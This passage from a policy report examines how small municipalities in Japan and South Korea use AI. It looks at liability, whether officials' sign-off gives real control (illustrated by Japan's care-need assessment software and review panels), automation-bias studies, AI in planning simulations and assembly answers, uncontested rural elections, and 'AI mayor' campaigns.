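In both countries, the municipality normally pays damages if an official exercising public authority unlawfully harms someone, whether intentionally or through negligence. It can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A clerk who missed a plausible-looking error would therefore rarely pay personally. The mayor, who has formal authority over the decision, would answer to the assembly and the voters but would not usually pay either.

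These rules assume that an official was at fault, which is harder to show if nobody looked at the case. A court might then have to look for negligence in how the county chose, tested or monitored the software. The May 2026 draft from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) makes the state or public body liable for unlawful acts by AI agents, as it is for those of its staff. A resident would then know whom to sue, but the draft leaves open how much checking the authority had to do.

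The ministry is especially unsure about AI that is much more accurate than people, such as image recognition that looks for decay in infrastructure, because officials who second-guess it could add mistakes. The draft therefore discusses replacing the duty to check each output with a duty to design the whole system well, though it might keep the strictest duty to check where lives are at risk. A town without an engineer might be unable to meet a strict duty, but a looser one could leave nobody in the town hall responsible for noticing that a bridge is unsafe.

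A municipality could try to recover its losses from the supplier, depending on their contract and on whether it could prove the software was faulty. For that it would need good logs and somebody who could read them. The 2025 interim report warned that governments without their own expertise can become tied to one supplier and find it harder to control. A related question is who is responsible for contracts that AI agents make, which was among the topics of a Japanese government panel's first meeting on 24 November 2026. 日本時事新聞 reported that the panel planned to agree on a basic approach to regulation by the end of the year.

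Hwang (황정윤), a researcher at the Korea Research Institute for Local Administration, is more worried about how responsibility is divided between levels of government. In *AI 시대, 지방행정의 역할에 대한 고찰*, Hwang warns that the national government could set the standard models and performance targets while municipalities apply them and take the blame for the results. The essay cites Michigan, where an automated system wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Hwang proposes that governments assess each system in advance and decide who would be responsible for its errors. Municipalities should also have the power to adjust a national model and make exceptions. Without that power, a county that found the model had wrongly assessed the gifts from Mr Han's cousin might be unable to correct the setting before the next applicant was refused for the same reason.

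## Does an official's approval keep the decision in human hands?

An official's approval can be enough in law to make an AI system's output a human decision, but the official may have had no influence on it. Suppose an AI system recommends refusing Mrs Endo a care allowance, and the clerk whose approval is needed has forty more cases to finish by five o'clock. The screen shows a name, a recommendation and a button. The clerk acts with the mayor's formal authority, but the people who set up the system largely control the decision.

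Human sign-off, meaning an official's approval of an AI output before it takes effect, amounts to control only under four conditions:

- The official has enough time to examine the case.
- The official can see the evidence as well as the recommendation, and some of that evidence did not pass through the AI system.
- The official knows enough about the subject to recognise a wrong answer.
- The official is free to refuse, which means that a refusal changes the outcome and costs the official no more trouble than an approval.

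All four conditions are necessary. An engineer with plenty of time cannot judge a bridge from a risk score alone, and a clerk with all the drawings may not understand them. The last condition is easy to overlook. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation to a supervisor, a busy clerk has a reason to approve.

### Care assessments by software and panel

Japan's long-term care insurance scheme has used software to make a first assessment of applicants since it began in April 2000. An older person who wants a home helper or a place in a care home applies to the municipality, which assigns one of seven levels of need or finds that the person does not qualify. The level determines how much care the insurance pays for.

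The health ministry sets out the software's calculation in *要介護認定の認定審査期間について* (厚生労働省, 2024). It works like this:

1. A surveyor visits the applicant and answers 74 set questions, for instance about swallowing, washing and handling money. The surveyor also writes notes on anything the questions miss, and the applicant's doctor writes an opinion.
2. The software takes the 74 answers and five items from the doctor's opinion. Following branching diagrams, it estimates the minutes of care the person needs in each of eight areas, such as meals, toileting and behaviour linked to dementia.
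3. It adds up the minutes and converts the total into a level. Under 25 minutes the person gets nothing, 50 to 70 minutes is care level 2, 70 to 90 is level 3, and 110 or more is level 5, the highest.

A panel of people from health care, medicine and welfare then makes the second assessment. Its members read the surveyor's notes and the doctor's opinion, and can raise or lower the software's result. The municipality bases its decision on the panel's assessment.

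A hypothetical applicant, Mr Ueda, gives answers that come to 68 minutes, and the software puts him at level 2. According to the notes, he gets up several times a night and tries to leave the house, and his daughter has to stop him. The panel may conclude that this takes more care than the answers captured and raise him to level 3.

A panel cannot raise an applicant's result on the grounds that he is 91 or has cancer. Guidance from the city of Matsuyama, *変更申請をされる場合に確認していただきたい事項* (松山市), lists factors that panels must disregard when they change a result, including age, illness as such, whether the person lives at home or in an institution, and anything the software has already counted. These limits narrow the panel's freedom to reject the software's result, but they also stop one town's panel from being far more generous than another's.

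The panels do well on information and competence because the notes never go through the software and the members are professionals. Both advantages depend on the local supply of professionals. Panels normally have five members, but Funabashi City's (船橋市) rules, *船橋市介護認定審査会運営要綱*, allow as few as three for renewals or where members are very hard to find. According to a handbook for panel members, *介護認定審査会委員テキスト* (2009), municipal staff cannot normally sit on a panel, but qualified staff who do not handle care insurance may serve where outsiders are scarce. A mountain village is much more likely than a city to need these exceptions, and so to have a smaller and less independent panel.

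A panel also relies on the surveyor. In a 2002 report, the internal affairs ministry found that 82 of the 87 municipalities it examined contracted out some or all of their survey visits. *要介護認定の迅速化・正確性確保について* (厚生労働省, 2024) describes cases in which care homes had falsified the answers so that residents seemed to need more care. A panel will approve a wrong result if the form is false, however carefully it reads it. Since 2006, municipalities have had to carry out most first-time surveys themselves or give them to designated non-commercial bodies.

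### How often do panels change the result?

Panels used to change more than a quarter of the software's results. The first three rows below come from the health ministry's *二次判定での一次判定結果の変更割合の比較* (厚生労働省, 2009), and the last comes from *要介護認定事務の簡素化・効率化等についての調査分析* (Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting, 2017), a study for the same ministry.

| Period | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
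| April–May 2005 | 19.9% | 71.1% | 9.0% |
| April–May 2008 | 20.4% | 72.2% | 7.4% |
| April–May 2009, new software | 18.6% | 78.3% | 3.1% |
| January–March 2016, renewals only | 11.7% | 85.2% | 3.1% |

The last row defines a change more broadly than the ministry usually does. By the usual definition, Mitsubishi UFJ put the overall rate at about 10% and falling. The rate is even lower in a similar two-stage scheme for disability support, where panels raised 4.5% of 292,606 results and lowered 0.3% in the year to September 2024, according to 厚生労働省's *障害支援区分の審査判定実績（令和５年10月～令和６年9月）*.

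The fall is at least partly due to the software making a correction that panels used to make, so it doesn't by itself show that panels have become rubber stamps. People with dementia who can still walk well often need more care than their answers suggest, and panels used to raise many of them to a higher care level. For the 2009 revision, analysts took 34,401 past cases, compared those that panels had raised with the rest, and identified the patterns of answers that distinguished them. The software now uses these patterns to add extra care time automatically. In early 2016 it did so for 26,513 renewals.

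Panels change fewer results partly because the software now includes some of the judgements they used to make. This may not have harmed applicants. But the judgement about dementia is now built into a table of scores, and a panel that changed its view of such cases would have to overrule the table one person at a time.

The remaining changes look like real supervision by people who know what the work involves. Mitsubishi UFJ studied 759,339 renewals and found that panels changed the result most often near the boundaries between levels, where a few minutes make the difference. Panels also corrected for a specific weakness in the software. Among people at care level 4, they raised the level of 48.8% of those who could not swallow, compared with 5.9% of the others.

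Panels raised the result in 45.5% of cases where the software gave a lower level than the person's previous one, compared with 2.8% of other cases. Cases where the software gave a lower level account for 81% of all increases (72,668 of 89,198). Panels may have seen that the person had not improved, or they may have been reluctant to take away services the person was used to, and the change rate can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

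National averages also hide local differences. The health ministry sends experts to observe panels and gives municipalities a tool for comparing their panels' results. Nara Prefecture compared change rates across its municipalities in *介護給付や要介護認定の地域差分析等* (奈良県, 2018). In small places, chance makes such comparisons difficult. One small town in the ministry's slides had 115 renewals in six months. If its panel changed 10% of results in the long run, it would change about 12 of these on average, but chance could easily produce any number from 5 to 18, or 4% to 16%, without any difference in how carefully the panel worked.

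Even within one city, how often a panel overrules the software can also depend on who applies. In Hitachi, a city northeast of Tokyo, some people ask for a new assessment because their condition has worsened, but the software gives them the same level as before. Between the 2018 and 2022 financial years, the panel overruled the software and raised the level in 44% to 68% of these cases, according to *区分変更申請の精査について* (日立市). (The city appears to have calculated the 68%, for 2021, differently from the other years. Its usual method would give 51%.)

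### Approving cases in a batch

Since April 2018, municipalities have been able to use a simplified panel review for the most predictable cases. The applicant must be 65 or over and renewing an assessment that was valid for at least a year, and the software must give the same level as last time. People within three minutes of the next level up do not qualify, so Mr Ueda, two minutes short of level 3, would still get a full review. If the software places someone at one of two similar levels, it must also rate their condition as stable.

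In the second half of the 2022 financial year, 370,581 renewals met the conditions for simplified review, and municipalities used it for 52.7% of them, up from 36.8% two years earlier. The health ministry interviewed six municipalities that used it. In all six, the panel approved these cases as a batch, and four did not send panel members the documents beforehand. One of the six, a medium-sized city, said it could not tell how reliable the results were.

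Before the reform, Mitsubishi UFJ simulated a rule similar to batch approval. Panels would still have reviewed cases where the software's level differed from the previous one, where the person could not swallow, or where the total was within five minutes of the next level. That would have cut the renewals needing review from 759,339 to 404,696. In the other 354,643, the rule would have missed the changes panels actually made, which raised the level in 1.3% of cases and lowered it in 0.4%.

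354,643 × 1.7% ≈ 6,000

Panels could have skipped nearly half of the renewals and still made about 95% of their changes. But in those three months, about 4,600 people would have stayed at a lower level than a panel would have given them, and few of them would have known.

In 2021, some local governments proposed going further by having panels give blanket consent in advance, so that municipalities would not have to notify them of simplified cases. The health ministry's advisory council urged caution in December 2022, arguing that fairness and medical soundness would be hard to guarantee without deliberation by impartial experts. Under the proposal, panels would have kept their formal role but had no influence over the results of individual simplified cases.

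AI may soon be used in the panel's half of the work. The government plans to widen the simplified review and run a model project on AI in panels, with conclusions due by the 2026 financial year and action in 2027, according to *要介護認定について* (厚生労働省, 2025). Takahashi leads a project to build a system that assists panels, and published the first year's results in *機械学習を用いた介護認定審査会の審査判定プロセス等を補助するシステムを開発するための研究* (高橋, 2026). The team analysed which factors were associated with changed results, and whether the wording of surveyors' notes in Tsukuba was associated with increases. It also tested how well software could read doctors' opinions.

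A system like this could point a tired panel to the sentence about Mr Ueda's nights. But it would also process the notes, which are now the panel's main evidence that doesn't come from the software. If members started reading a summary and a predicted result instead of the notes, they would be using one program's output to check another's.

### Do people defer to software?

Researchers often warn of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Some of the best-known experiments on government decisions, now a few years old, show a more complicated pattern.

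Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias, which would have led participants to follow the algorithm more often than the expert.

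The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly pursued thousands of families over childcare benefits, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert.

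These results compare algorithmic advice with human advice, and people may follow both too readily, so the results do not show that officials check algorithms well. A clerk in a small town hall would also be most tempted to click "approve" when other cases are waiting, and participants had no such queue.

Dutch police officers behaved similarly in *'Just like I thought'* (2023), an experiment with a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers might correct a faulty system when it contradicts what they know, but they would be less likely to notice an error they share with it, and a fair system would do little to correct their prejudices. The result on explanations also counts against the common hope that a good explanation will make an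 official's approval meaningful.

The legal scholar Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do this. He also argued that, because the policies provide a safeguard that does not work, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and suppliers to escape blame. In an article that the Berkman Klein Center summarised in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green and a co-author wrote that even "meaningful" human involvement is no antidote to such harm.

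Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and would give the public a chance to review and reject the plan. Nomura's test of the shelved child-abuse tool came close to the justification and evidence Green asks of agencies.

The care panels are a partial counterexample to the claim that people cannot oversee software. They have changed hundreds of thousands of results, often for good reasons. But they have professional members, separate evidence and a legal duty to review, which is expensive. Hitachi puts the administrative cost of each assessment at about 10,000 yen, and no town hall will spend that on every letter or address change an AI system handles. *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) reports Green's comment that overseers in more ordinary arrangements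 often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

Recent Korean research is mainly about whether municipalities are ready to supervise AI. In Park's 2025 survey, municipal officials rated their willingness to learn about generative AI at 5.49 out of 7, but their knowledge and skills at 4.88 and their municipality's rules at 4.66. These ratings are the officials' own opinions, and many of those surveyed were IT staff, so a welfare clerk in a rural county may well know less.

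Hwang argues that officials need to be able to interpret an algorithm's results, recognise when they conflict with local conditions, and correct them, but do not need to be able to build one. If officials lack those skills and have little time or money, Hwang expects the system to make the judgement and the official merely to approve it. In 2025 only six of South Korea's provinces and metropolitan cities had a bureau-level AI department, and the municipalities below them had less money for one.

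### Trust is not control

Residents seldom see how an official reviews a case, but they are more likely to hear that someone does. Naomi Aoki (2021) tested the effect of that assurance in an online experiment in Japan on using AI to draw up nursing care plans. People trusted the use of AI more when they were told that humans would stay involved in the decisions.

The experiment measured trust in a description of human review. Participants couldn't know whether the reviewer would spend half an hour or five seconds on a care plan, and the description would have been true either way. A town could therefore raise public trust by announcing that an official approves every decision, without giving officials any more control over those decisions. The announcement could even do harm if residents who believed it became less likely to appeal.

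Residents would learn more if a municipality published how long officials spend on each case and how often they reject the system's recommendation. The rejection rate alone is ambiguous, as the care panels show, because a low rate can mean either that the software is good or that officials are inattentive. To find out which, a supervisor could add some cases with deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue, count how many the officials catch, and stop the rest before they reach a resident.

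### Checking 120 cases a day

Suppose an AI system prepares 120 decisions a day for an office shared by several towns and gets 2% of them wrong, an average of 2.4 errors a day. An official needs three minutes to check a case and notices half of the errors in the cases they check. Checking all 120 takes six hours, most of one person's working day.

| | Time spent | Errors caught per day | Errors that take effect per day |
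|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 120 cases | 6 hours | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Check a random 10% | 36 minutes | 0.12 | 2.28 |

Over a month of 20 working days, full checking lets 24 errors through and the random sample lets through about 46. The labour saving that the internal affairs ministry's study group has been debating therefore comes with about 22 more errors a month, a large difference for residents.

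Both arrangements catch 0.2 errors per hour, because a random case is just as likely to be wrong as any other. A sample is useful mainly for estimating the system's error rate, and a hurried check makes that estimate too low. After a month the official would have checked 240 cases and found two or three errors, which suggests an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%.

The office could instead spend 15 minutes on each of the 12 sampled cases. This would take three hours a day, half the time of full checking. An official who then noticed nearly every error would find about five a month. That is still few, but if two or three of them had the same cause, such as a form that the system misreads, correcting that cause would also prevent the mistake in all the unchecked cases.

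Choosing cases by risk would do better still, if the office knew where errors were likely. The care data are encouraging, since nearly all of the panels' changes fell in about half of the renewals. But that pattern emerged only after panels had reviewed every case for years. A town that starts with a 10% sample will not have such a record to learn from.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that officials notice half of the errors. With an error rate of 2%, an official who approved all 120 cases without reading them would be right 98% of the time. Weeks can pass in which careful checking makes no visible difference, so attention is likely to slip. If officials noticed only a tenth of the errors, full checking would still take six hours a day but catch only about five errors a month.

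### Officials also make mistakes

Defenders of AI in town halls can reply that the alternative is often a general clerk who covers three jobs and is working late, not a careful expert with plenty of time. If such clerks make more mistakes than the software, even poorly supervised software would be an improvement.

This argument depends on how often officials working without AI make wrong decisions. In the figures above, 1.2 of the 120 decisions (1%) go wrong with full checking and 2.28 (1.9%) with the random sample. If officials without AI get 4% wrong, both arrangements are better for residents. If they get 1.5% wrong, full checking is still better than no AI, but the sample is worse. Municipalities rarely know their own error rate, because nobody rechecks decisions unless someone complains.

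A randomized trial would settle much of this. Several municipalities could assign similar cases at random to officials working alone, to the AI system alone, and to officials who approve the system's output. The officials would need their normal workload, since a test with rested volunteers would not show how officials decide at work. Experts would then judge whether each decision was right, without knowing how it had been made.

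They would have to look at the kinds of error as well as the number. A tired clerk's mistakes tend to be scattered, while software may make the same mistake for every applicant who receives irregular gifts or lives with a relative. A repeated mistake is easier to correct once somebody finds it, but until then it always affects the same sort of person. The trial should also run long enough to show whether officials who only approve decisions gradually lose the ability to make them.

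It would need about 6,900 cases, 2,300 in each of the three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%. The shared office could supply them in about three months, but a village with 50 cases a year would take about 138 years.

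## What part does AI play in planning and elected government?

A town handles a benefit claim or an address change by applying an existing rule to one person's case, but in planning it decides which benefits and services to offer. A shrinking town has to choose whether to keep both of its primary schools, how far up the valley the bus should run, and whether to keep repairing the water main to a hamlet of nine households. Officials prepare these choices, the mayor proposes them, and the assembly votes on the money.

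South Korea's rural basic income pilot requires both casework and decisions by county leaders. It pays residents of ten counties 150,000 won a month until the end of 2027, and each county covers 30% of the cost, according to *지방시대*, the magazine of the Governors Association of Korea (대한민국시도지사협의회, 2026). Software could do much of the casework of checking that applicants really live in the county. But the leaders of a county of 30,000 people first had to decide whether to apply and what other spending to give up, because the county's share would be about 16 billion won a year (150,000 × 12 × 30,000 × 0.3 = 16.2 billion).

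Mistakes in planning are also harder to find. A family whose bus stops running usually has no decision letter to appeal against, and nobody can look up how many schools a town should have. A plan's failure may take twenty years to become obvious, and by then people will disagree about its cause.

### Twenty thousand futures

The best-known Japanese attempt to use AI in planning predates ChatGPT by five years. In *AIの活用により、持続可能な日本の未来に向けた政策を提言*, Kyoto University and Hitachi (2017) simulated the country's future up to 2052. People and software took turns:

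1. Researchers at the university chose 149 factors, such as births, government debt and poverty, and linked those they thought affected one another.
2. Software ran this model about 20,000 times with random variations, then sorted the results into 23 groups of similar futures.
3. Working backward from the end, the software found when the groups had separated. It then changed each factor slightly at that point to see which future became more likely.
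4. The researchers rated the groups and wrote the policy advice.

The researchers concluded that Japan's main choice was between concentrating its population in cities and dispersing it more widely. The two paths would separate eight to ten years later, between 2025 and 2027, and would not meet again. They preferred dispersal and recommended environmental taxes, local renewable energy and better rural public transport.

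Hiroi Yoshinori, the public policy scholar who led the work, later presented the ratings in slides published by the Cabinet Office (内閣府, 2020). These are the ratings for the best dispersed futures and for the city-centred ones:

| Field | Best dispersed futures | City-centred futures |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Good | Poor |
| Public finances | Middling | Good |
| Regions | Good | Poor |
| Environment | Middling | Good |
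| Jobs | Middling | Good |
| Inequality | Good | Poor |
| Health | Middling | Poor |
| Happiness | Good | Poor |

The software did not choose between these columns. If a good rating earns two points and a middling one earns one, dispersal scores 12 and the cities score 6. To prefer the cities, someone who cared mainly about public finances, the environment and jobs would have to weight each of those fields more than three times as heavily as the others. The preference for dispersal is therefore fairly robust to different weights, if one accepts the ratings and the list of fields. But only four of the 23 groups did this well. In others the population also spread out, but public finances or the environment collapsed.

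The list of factors matters more than the number of runs. "Morality" was the second-strongest influence toward dispersal, behind population but ahead of a carbon tax and local transport. The strongest influence toward concentration in the cities was concentration in a single centre, which is close to circular. Running the model 20,000 times explores what follows from the researchers' assumptions but does not test whether morality keeps people in the countryside.

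Hiroi argues that the method can correct human bias by listing futures that experts would not have imagined. That is an advantage, but it does not correct bias in the choice of links. The slides call AI an auxiliary tool and leave the model, the interpretation and the value judgements to people. In its review *政策提言AIの可能性と課題*, the Engineering Academy of Japan (日本工学アカデミー, 2019) expected policy problems to become too complex for people to handle unaided, but found many difficulties in the early trials.

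### Did it change Nagano's plans?

Nagano, a mountainous prefecture with 77 municipalities, was the first local government to try the method. In *ＡＩを活用した、長野県の持続可能な未来に向けた政策研究について*, Nagano Prefecture and its partners (長野県, 2019) describe a model with 283 factors and 676 links. Prefectural and company staff gave each link a strength and a delay. They assumed, for example, that if depopulation worsened by 1%, public transport passengers would fall by about 0.1% two years later. The software varied such figures at random between runs.

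Some of the links were hard to quantify. For example, staff assumed that if anxiety about the future rose by 1%, births would fall by 0.44% five years later, but there is no obvious way to measure such a rise in anxiety.

A separate model, for the area around a planned maglev station, assumed that the new railway would open in 2027, a date the railway company abandoned in 2024. All 20,000 runs used the wrong date, so the differences between them did not protect against the error.

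The prefecture repeated the exercise in 2022 for its next five-year plan, this time using 215 factors, all measurable, and estimating the 529 links between them from 22 years of data. According to the minutes of the prefecture's planning council (長野県総合計画審議会, 2022), an official described the method as sandwiching AI between people. Using real data was an improvement, but 22 years is a short record for estimating that many links. Two things that rose over that period, such as solar power and the number of very old people, can look connected when neither affects the other.

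The software produced seven groups of futures, and the prefecture rated each in twelve fields. In the prefecture's summary, the preferred group does at least as well as every other group in all twelve. The council therefore did not have to weigh jobs against the environment. This made the result easy to accept but less useful for a shrinking region, where the painful decisions are about what to give up. The factors also described the prefecture as a whole, so the model could not help anyone decide which valley should keep its clinic.

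It is doubtful that the simulation changed policy. In the simulation, the first turning point came in 2029, and the most important factor before then was the capacity of the prefecture's universities. Energy use, forests and public transport also ranked high. The prefecture's eventual eight priority projects (長野県) included attracting women and young people, cutting carbon emissions and making travel within Nagano easier, which fits those findings quite well.

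But the fit proves little, because most of these subjects were already on the agenda. The prefecture had committed itself to net-zero emissions by 2050, and council members had raised energy, public transport and opportunities for the young before they saw the results. The council heard about the simulation in a 75-minute meeting that also covered six other sets of papers and a lecture by Hiroi. The recommendation it sent to the prefecture that November (長野県, 2022) included the simulation as an appendix. The accompanying summary, *次期総合5か年計画の答申のポイント* (2022), credits outside contributions from residents' meetings, student proposals and two expert lectures, one of them Hiroi's. The simulation probably gave officials another argument for priorities they already had.

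Other governments have used the same tool, including Hyogo Prefecture and Maniwa, a small mountain city in Okayama. The developers have since built a global version with 294 indicators (Kyoto University and Hitachi, 2025).

South Korea's closest equivalent is more practical. The Governors Association's magazine interviewed the head of The Pict, a company in the rural province of Gangwon that builds digital twins, detailed virtual copies of real places. If a local government is considering a roundabout, the company can add traffic data to a model of the streets and simulate the effect before construction. It has also modelled erosion on the east coast so that officials can compare the shoreline over ten or twenty years. This is the company's own account, and it does not name a county that changed a decision. Officials can, however, check a roundabout forecast by counting cars a few months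 after the roundabout opens, much sooner than they can check a forecast for 2050.

### A village workshop and 731 draft plans

Nishiawakura, a village of about 1,300 people in Okayama Prefecture, used AI much more simply. It held a workshop and entered residents' comments into a generative AI system. The system summarised the village's strengths and weaknesses in each field, and people used the summary as a starting point for discussion, according to the internal affairs ministry's slides by Ishikawa (石川).

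A summary can still steer a discussion. Suppose that 30 of 40 residents mention the bus, nine mention the school and one says that the bridge to a hamlet shakes when a lorry crosses. A summary of common themes might leave out the bridge, although it could be the most urgent problem. A village can easily prevent this, because somebody can read all 40 comments in a quarter of an hour and the people who wrote them can object to the summary. A city with 10,000 comments would save much more time by using AI, but few people would be able to tell what was missing.

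Local governments increasingly use generative AI to write the documents that mayors and assemblies decide on. These are the uses they reported in the internal affairs ministry's (総務省) annual surveys:

| Document drafted with AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to expected assembly questions | 145 | 602 | 1,085 |
| Plans | 117 | 385 | 731 |
| Ordinances and other local rules | 33 | 167 | 416 |

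The figures again count uses, not municipalities, and much of the growth reflects the spread of generative AI. The use of AI to draft ordinances grew fastest, from a very low base.

"Plans" may also sound more important than the work it describes. The ministry's published example of time saved on plans and proposals comes from a city of 186,000 that expects to save 288 hours a year by using AI to research and outline feature articles for its newsletter. This is useful, but it doesn't involve major planning decisions such as where people should live.

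For a small village, the most tempting use of AI is probably drafting the growing number of plans that national laws require. A general clerk with no training in waste policy could have a model adapt a neighbouring town's plastic recycling plan in an afternoon. Small municipalities have long copied templates from ministries and neighbours, and little is lost if a plan exists mainly to satisfy the ministry. The danger is greater when the plan involves a real choice. A model working from other towns' school plans might propose merging two schools because most of those plans did, and a clerk short of time might not ask what it would cost to keep both open.

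### When AI writes both the question and the answer

In a Japanese assembly, members usually submit their questions several days before they ask them. Officials draft the answers, and the mayor or a head of department reads them out. The officials work many late nights before each session, which helps explain why drafting these answers is among the most popular uses of AI.

One city of 58,000, apparently Hyuga in southern Japan, connected its AI system to its past answers. The city received more than 150 questions and used AI for up to 96% of them. That figure includes using AI to prepare background material, so the share of answers AI wrote may be lower. The city reported less late-night overtime.

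Drawing on old answers keeps the city consistent, which matters because members will quote any contradiction. But it also makes outdated positions easy to repeat. If the mayor said last year that a bus route was too expensive, the draft will probably contain the same answer even if the fuel price has fallen since, so an official has to notice that the facts have changed.

Assembly members can use AI too. Suppose Ms Nishi, a member of a village assembly, asks a chatbot to suggest questions about the same bus route. It reads the published budget and suggests asking about the cost per passenger. The village's system finds last year's reply and drafts a polished answer. The exchange goes smoothly, but nobody mentions the three residents who take the 7.10 bus to dialysis. Ms Nishi might have learned about them by talking to people at the bus stop, but neither system had a document about them.

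There is a good argument for giving members these tools anyway. A village assembly member often has another job and no staff, while the mayor has the whole town hall staff. A model that compares five years of budgets could help Ms Nishi see that a contractor's fee has risen every year, and the mayor would have to explain why. AI might then strengthen the assembly's effective control instead of weakening it.

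AI may not save officials much time, however. If it halves the work of preparing an answer but also makes it easy for members to ask twice as many questions, officials will spend as much time on answers as before. Either way, spoken follow-up questions would be a useful check, because a mayor who understands the decision can answer them without a script.

### Elections that nobody contests

AI drafting matters less if elected officials still debate the result, but much of rural Japan has barely enough candidates for office. Under Japanese law, no vote is held when there are no more candidates than seats, and the candidates win automatically. In the nationwide local elections of April 2023, candidates won 1,250 of the 4,126 town and village assembly seats this way, or 30%. Twenty assemblies had too few candidates to fill their seats. More than half of the elections for town mayors and village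 heads were also uncontested.

Low pay is one reason, since few people of working age can live on what a village pays its assembly members. Another was a ban on members doing business with their own municipality, which excluded many local builders and shopkeepers. Parliament relaxed the ban in 2022 to allow contracts worth up to 3 million yen a year. AI could make the job easier by summarising papers, but it would not raise the pay or bring working-age people back to the village.

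South Korea also has uncontested elections, but the main cause seems to be different. In June 2022, four years before the latest local elections, 494 candidates won without a vote, up from 89 in 2018. Six of them were elected to head municipalities, three in rural counties (Haenam, Boseong and Yecheon) and three in urban districts of Gwangju and Daegu. All six places were in regions where one party is so dominant that its nomination often decides the election. Many council wards elect two members, and if the two main parties nominate one person each, nobody else may stand. This happens in Seoul too. South Korea's uncontested seats are therefore weaker evidence than Japan's of a shortage of rural candidates.

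The best-known response to the Japanese shortage came from Okawa, a village of about 400 people in the mountains of Kochi Prefecture. It was unclear who would fill the six seats in its assembly at the next election. In 2017 the village head began studying whether to replace the assembly with a general meeting of all voters, which the Local Autonomy Act allows towns and villages to do.

The idea has democratic appeal, but it posed serious practical problems. At least half of the voters would have to attend. In Okawa that meant about 175 people, many of them elderly and living far apart on steep roads. Utsuki, a tiny island village, is the only place known to have used such a meeting under the present law, and that was in the 1950s. Okawa's village head put the study on hold within months.

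The village then took a less drastic step and passed an ordinance clarifying which jobs a member could hold. In April 2019, seven people stood for the six seats, giving Okawa its first contested assembly election in eight years. One election does not prove that the ordinance was the reason, but it suggests that a shortage of candidates results partly from the rules on who can serve, and that a village can work on those rules before it looks for a substitute for its politicians.

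### The "AI mayor" of Tama

In April 2018 Matsuda Michihito ran for mayor of Tama, a city of nearly 150,000 in the suburbs of Tokyo, with posters of a silver robot and the promise of an "AI mayor". Matsuda planned for AI to analyse the city's budget and residents' petitions and to recommend policies without favouring vested interests. Matsuda was the legal candidate, although foreign news sites reported that a robot was running. Only a Japanese citizen aged 25 or over can stand for mayor, and Matsuda would have signed the decisions.

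Three people ran for mayor of Tama, so the city did not lack willing candidates. Matsuda came last with 4,013 votes, about 9%, and the sitting mayor won with 34,603. Nobody can tell how many of Matsuda's voters wanted AI to run the city and how many disliked the other two candidates.

Candidates in Britain and the United States later made similar promises and did worse:

| Election | AI brand | Legal candidate | Votes |
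|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, 2018 | "AI mayor" | Matsuda Michihito | 4,013 (9%) |
| UK parliament, Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | "AI Steve" | Steve Endacott | 179 (0.3%) |
| Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 (primary) | "VIC" | Victor Miller | 327 (3%) |

Miller went furthest in giving up control, promising to let a chatbot make the decisions and to act as its human representative. Endacott's system was supposed to collect policies from local people, who would then vote on them.

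Anno Takahiro, an AI engineer, has had more success by using AI to listen to voters. In the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, Anno used an AI avatar to answer voters' questions at any hour and software to analyse what people said about the manifesto. Anno came fifth with about 155,000 votes, and won a seat in the upper house of parliament the following year. Voters were choosing a person who used AI, and could hold Anno responsible for the manifesto.

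In September 2025 a small party called the Path to Rebirth announced that an AI would become its leader. The party's founder, Ishimaru Shinji, had been mayor of Akitakata, a shrinking city in Hiroshima Prefecture. The party still needed a human as its formal leader, and a doctoral student took that role. It had won no seats, so the AI had no public power.

In 2022, a video circulated in South Korea in which an AI-generated version of President Yoon Suk Yeol appeared to support a candidate for head of Namhae, a rural county on the south coast. The candidate lost. Since 2024, the law has banned realistic AI-generated campaign videos in the 90 days before an election.

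None of these candidates won the office they sought while campaigning on AI, but all of them faced opponents. Such a candidate might win more easily in a depopulating Japanese village. Candidates for village head don't have to live there, and if nobody else stood, someone who promised to follow an AI system's advice would take office without receiving any votes. A local person would probably run after hearing of the candidacy. If nobody did, the assembly could reject the new head's budget, and residents could petition for a vote to remove the head. Japanese law normally bars such petitions during a head's first year, but not if the head won unopposed. In a village with 350 voters, 117 signatures would force the vote.

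## Where does power go when small municipalities share systems and hand over tasks?

A village head who wins office unopposed has the same legal powers as any other, but may lack the staff to use them. A town that cannot fill its posts can get the work done in several ways, which differ in who makes the decisions afterwards.

### What can a town do about an empty post?

| Option | Who does the work | Who has formal authority | What the town needs to keep effective control |
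|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | Its own officials | The town | Applicants |
| Share staff | Specialists it recruits with others | The town | A say in their priorities |
| Buy or outsource jointly | A company | The town | Someone who can judge the company's work |
| Substitute execution | The prefecture or a neighbour | The town | Someone who can judge their work |
| Set up a joint body | A separate public body | The joint body | Seats on its assembly |
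| Entrust the task | The prefecture or a neighbour | Whoever receives the task | A good agreement |
| Merge | A larger municipality | The larger municipality | Votes there |
| Use AI | Software | The town | The ability to check and change it |

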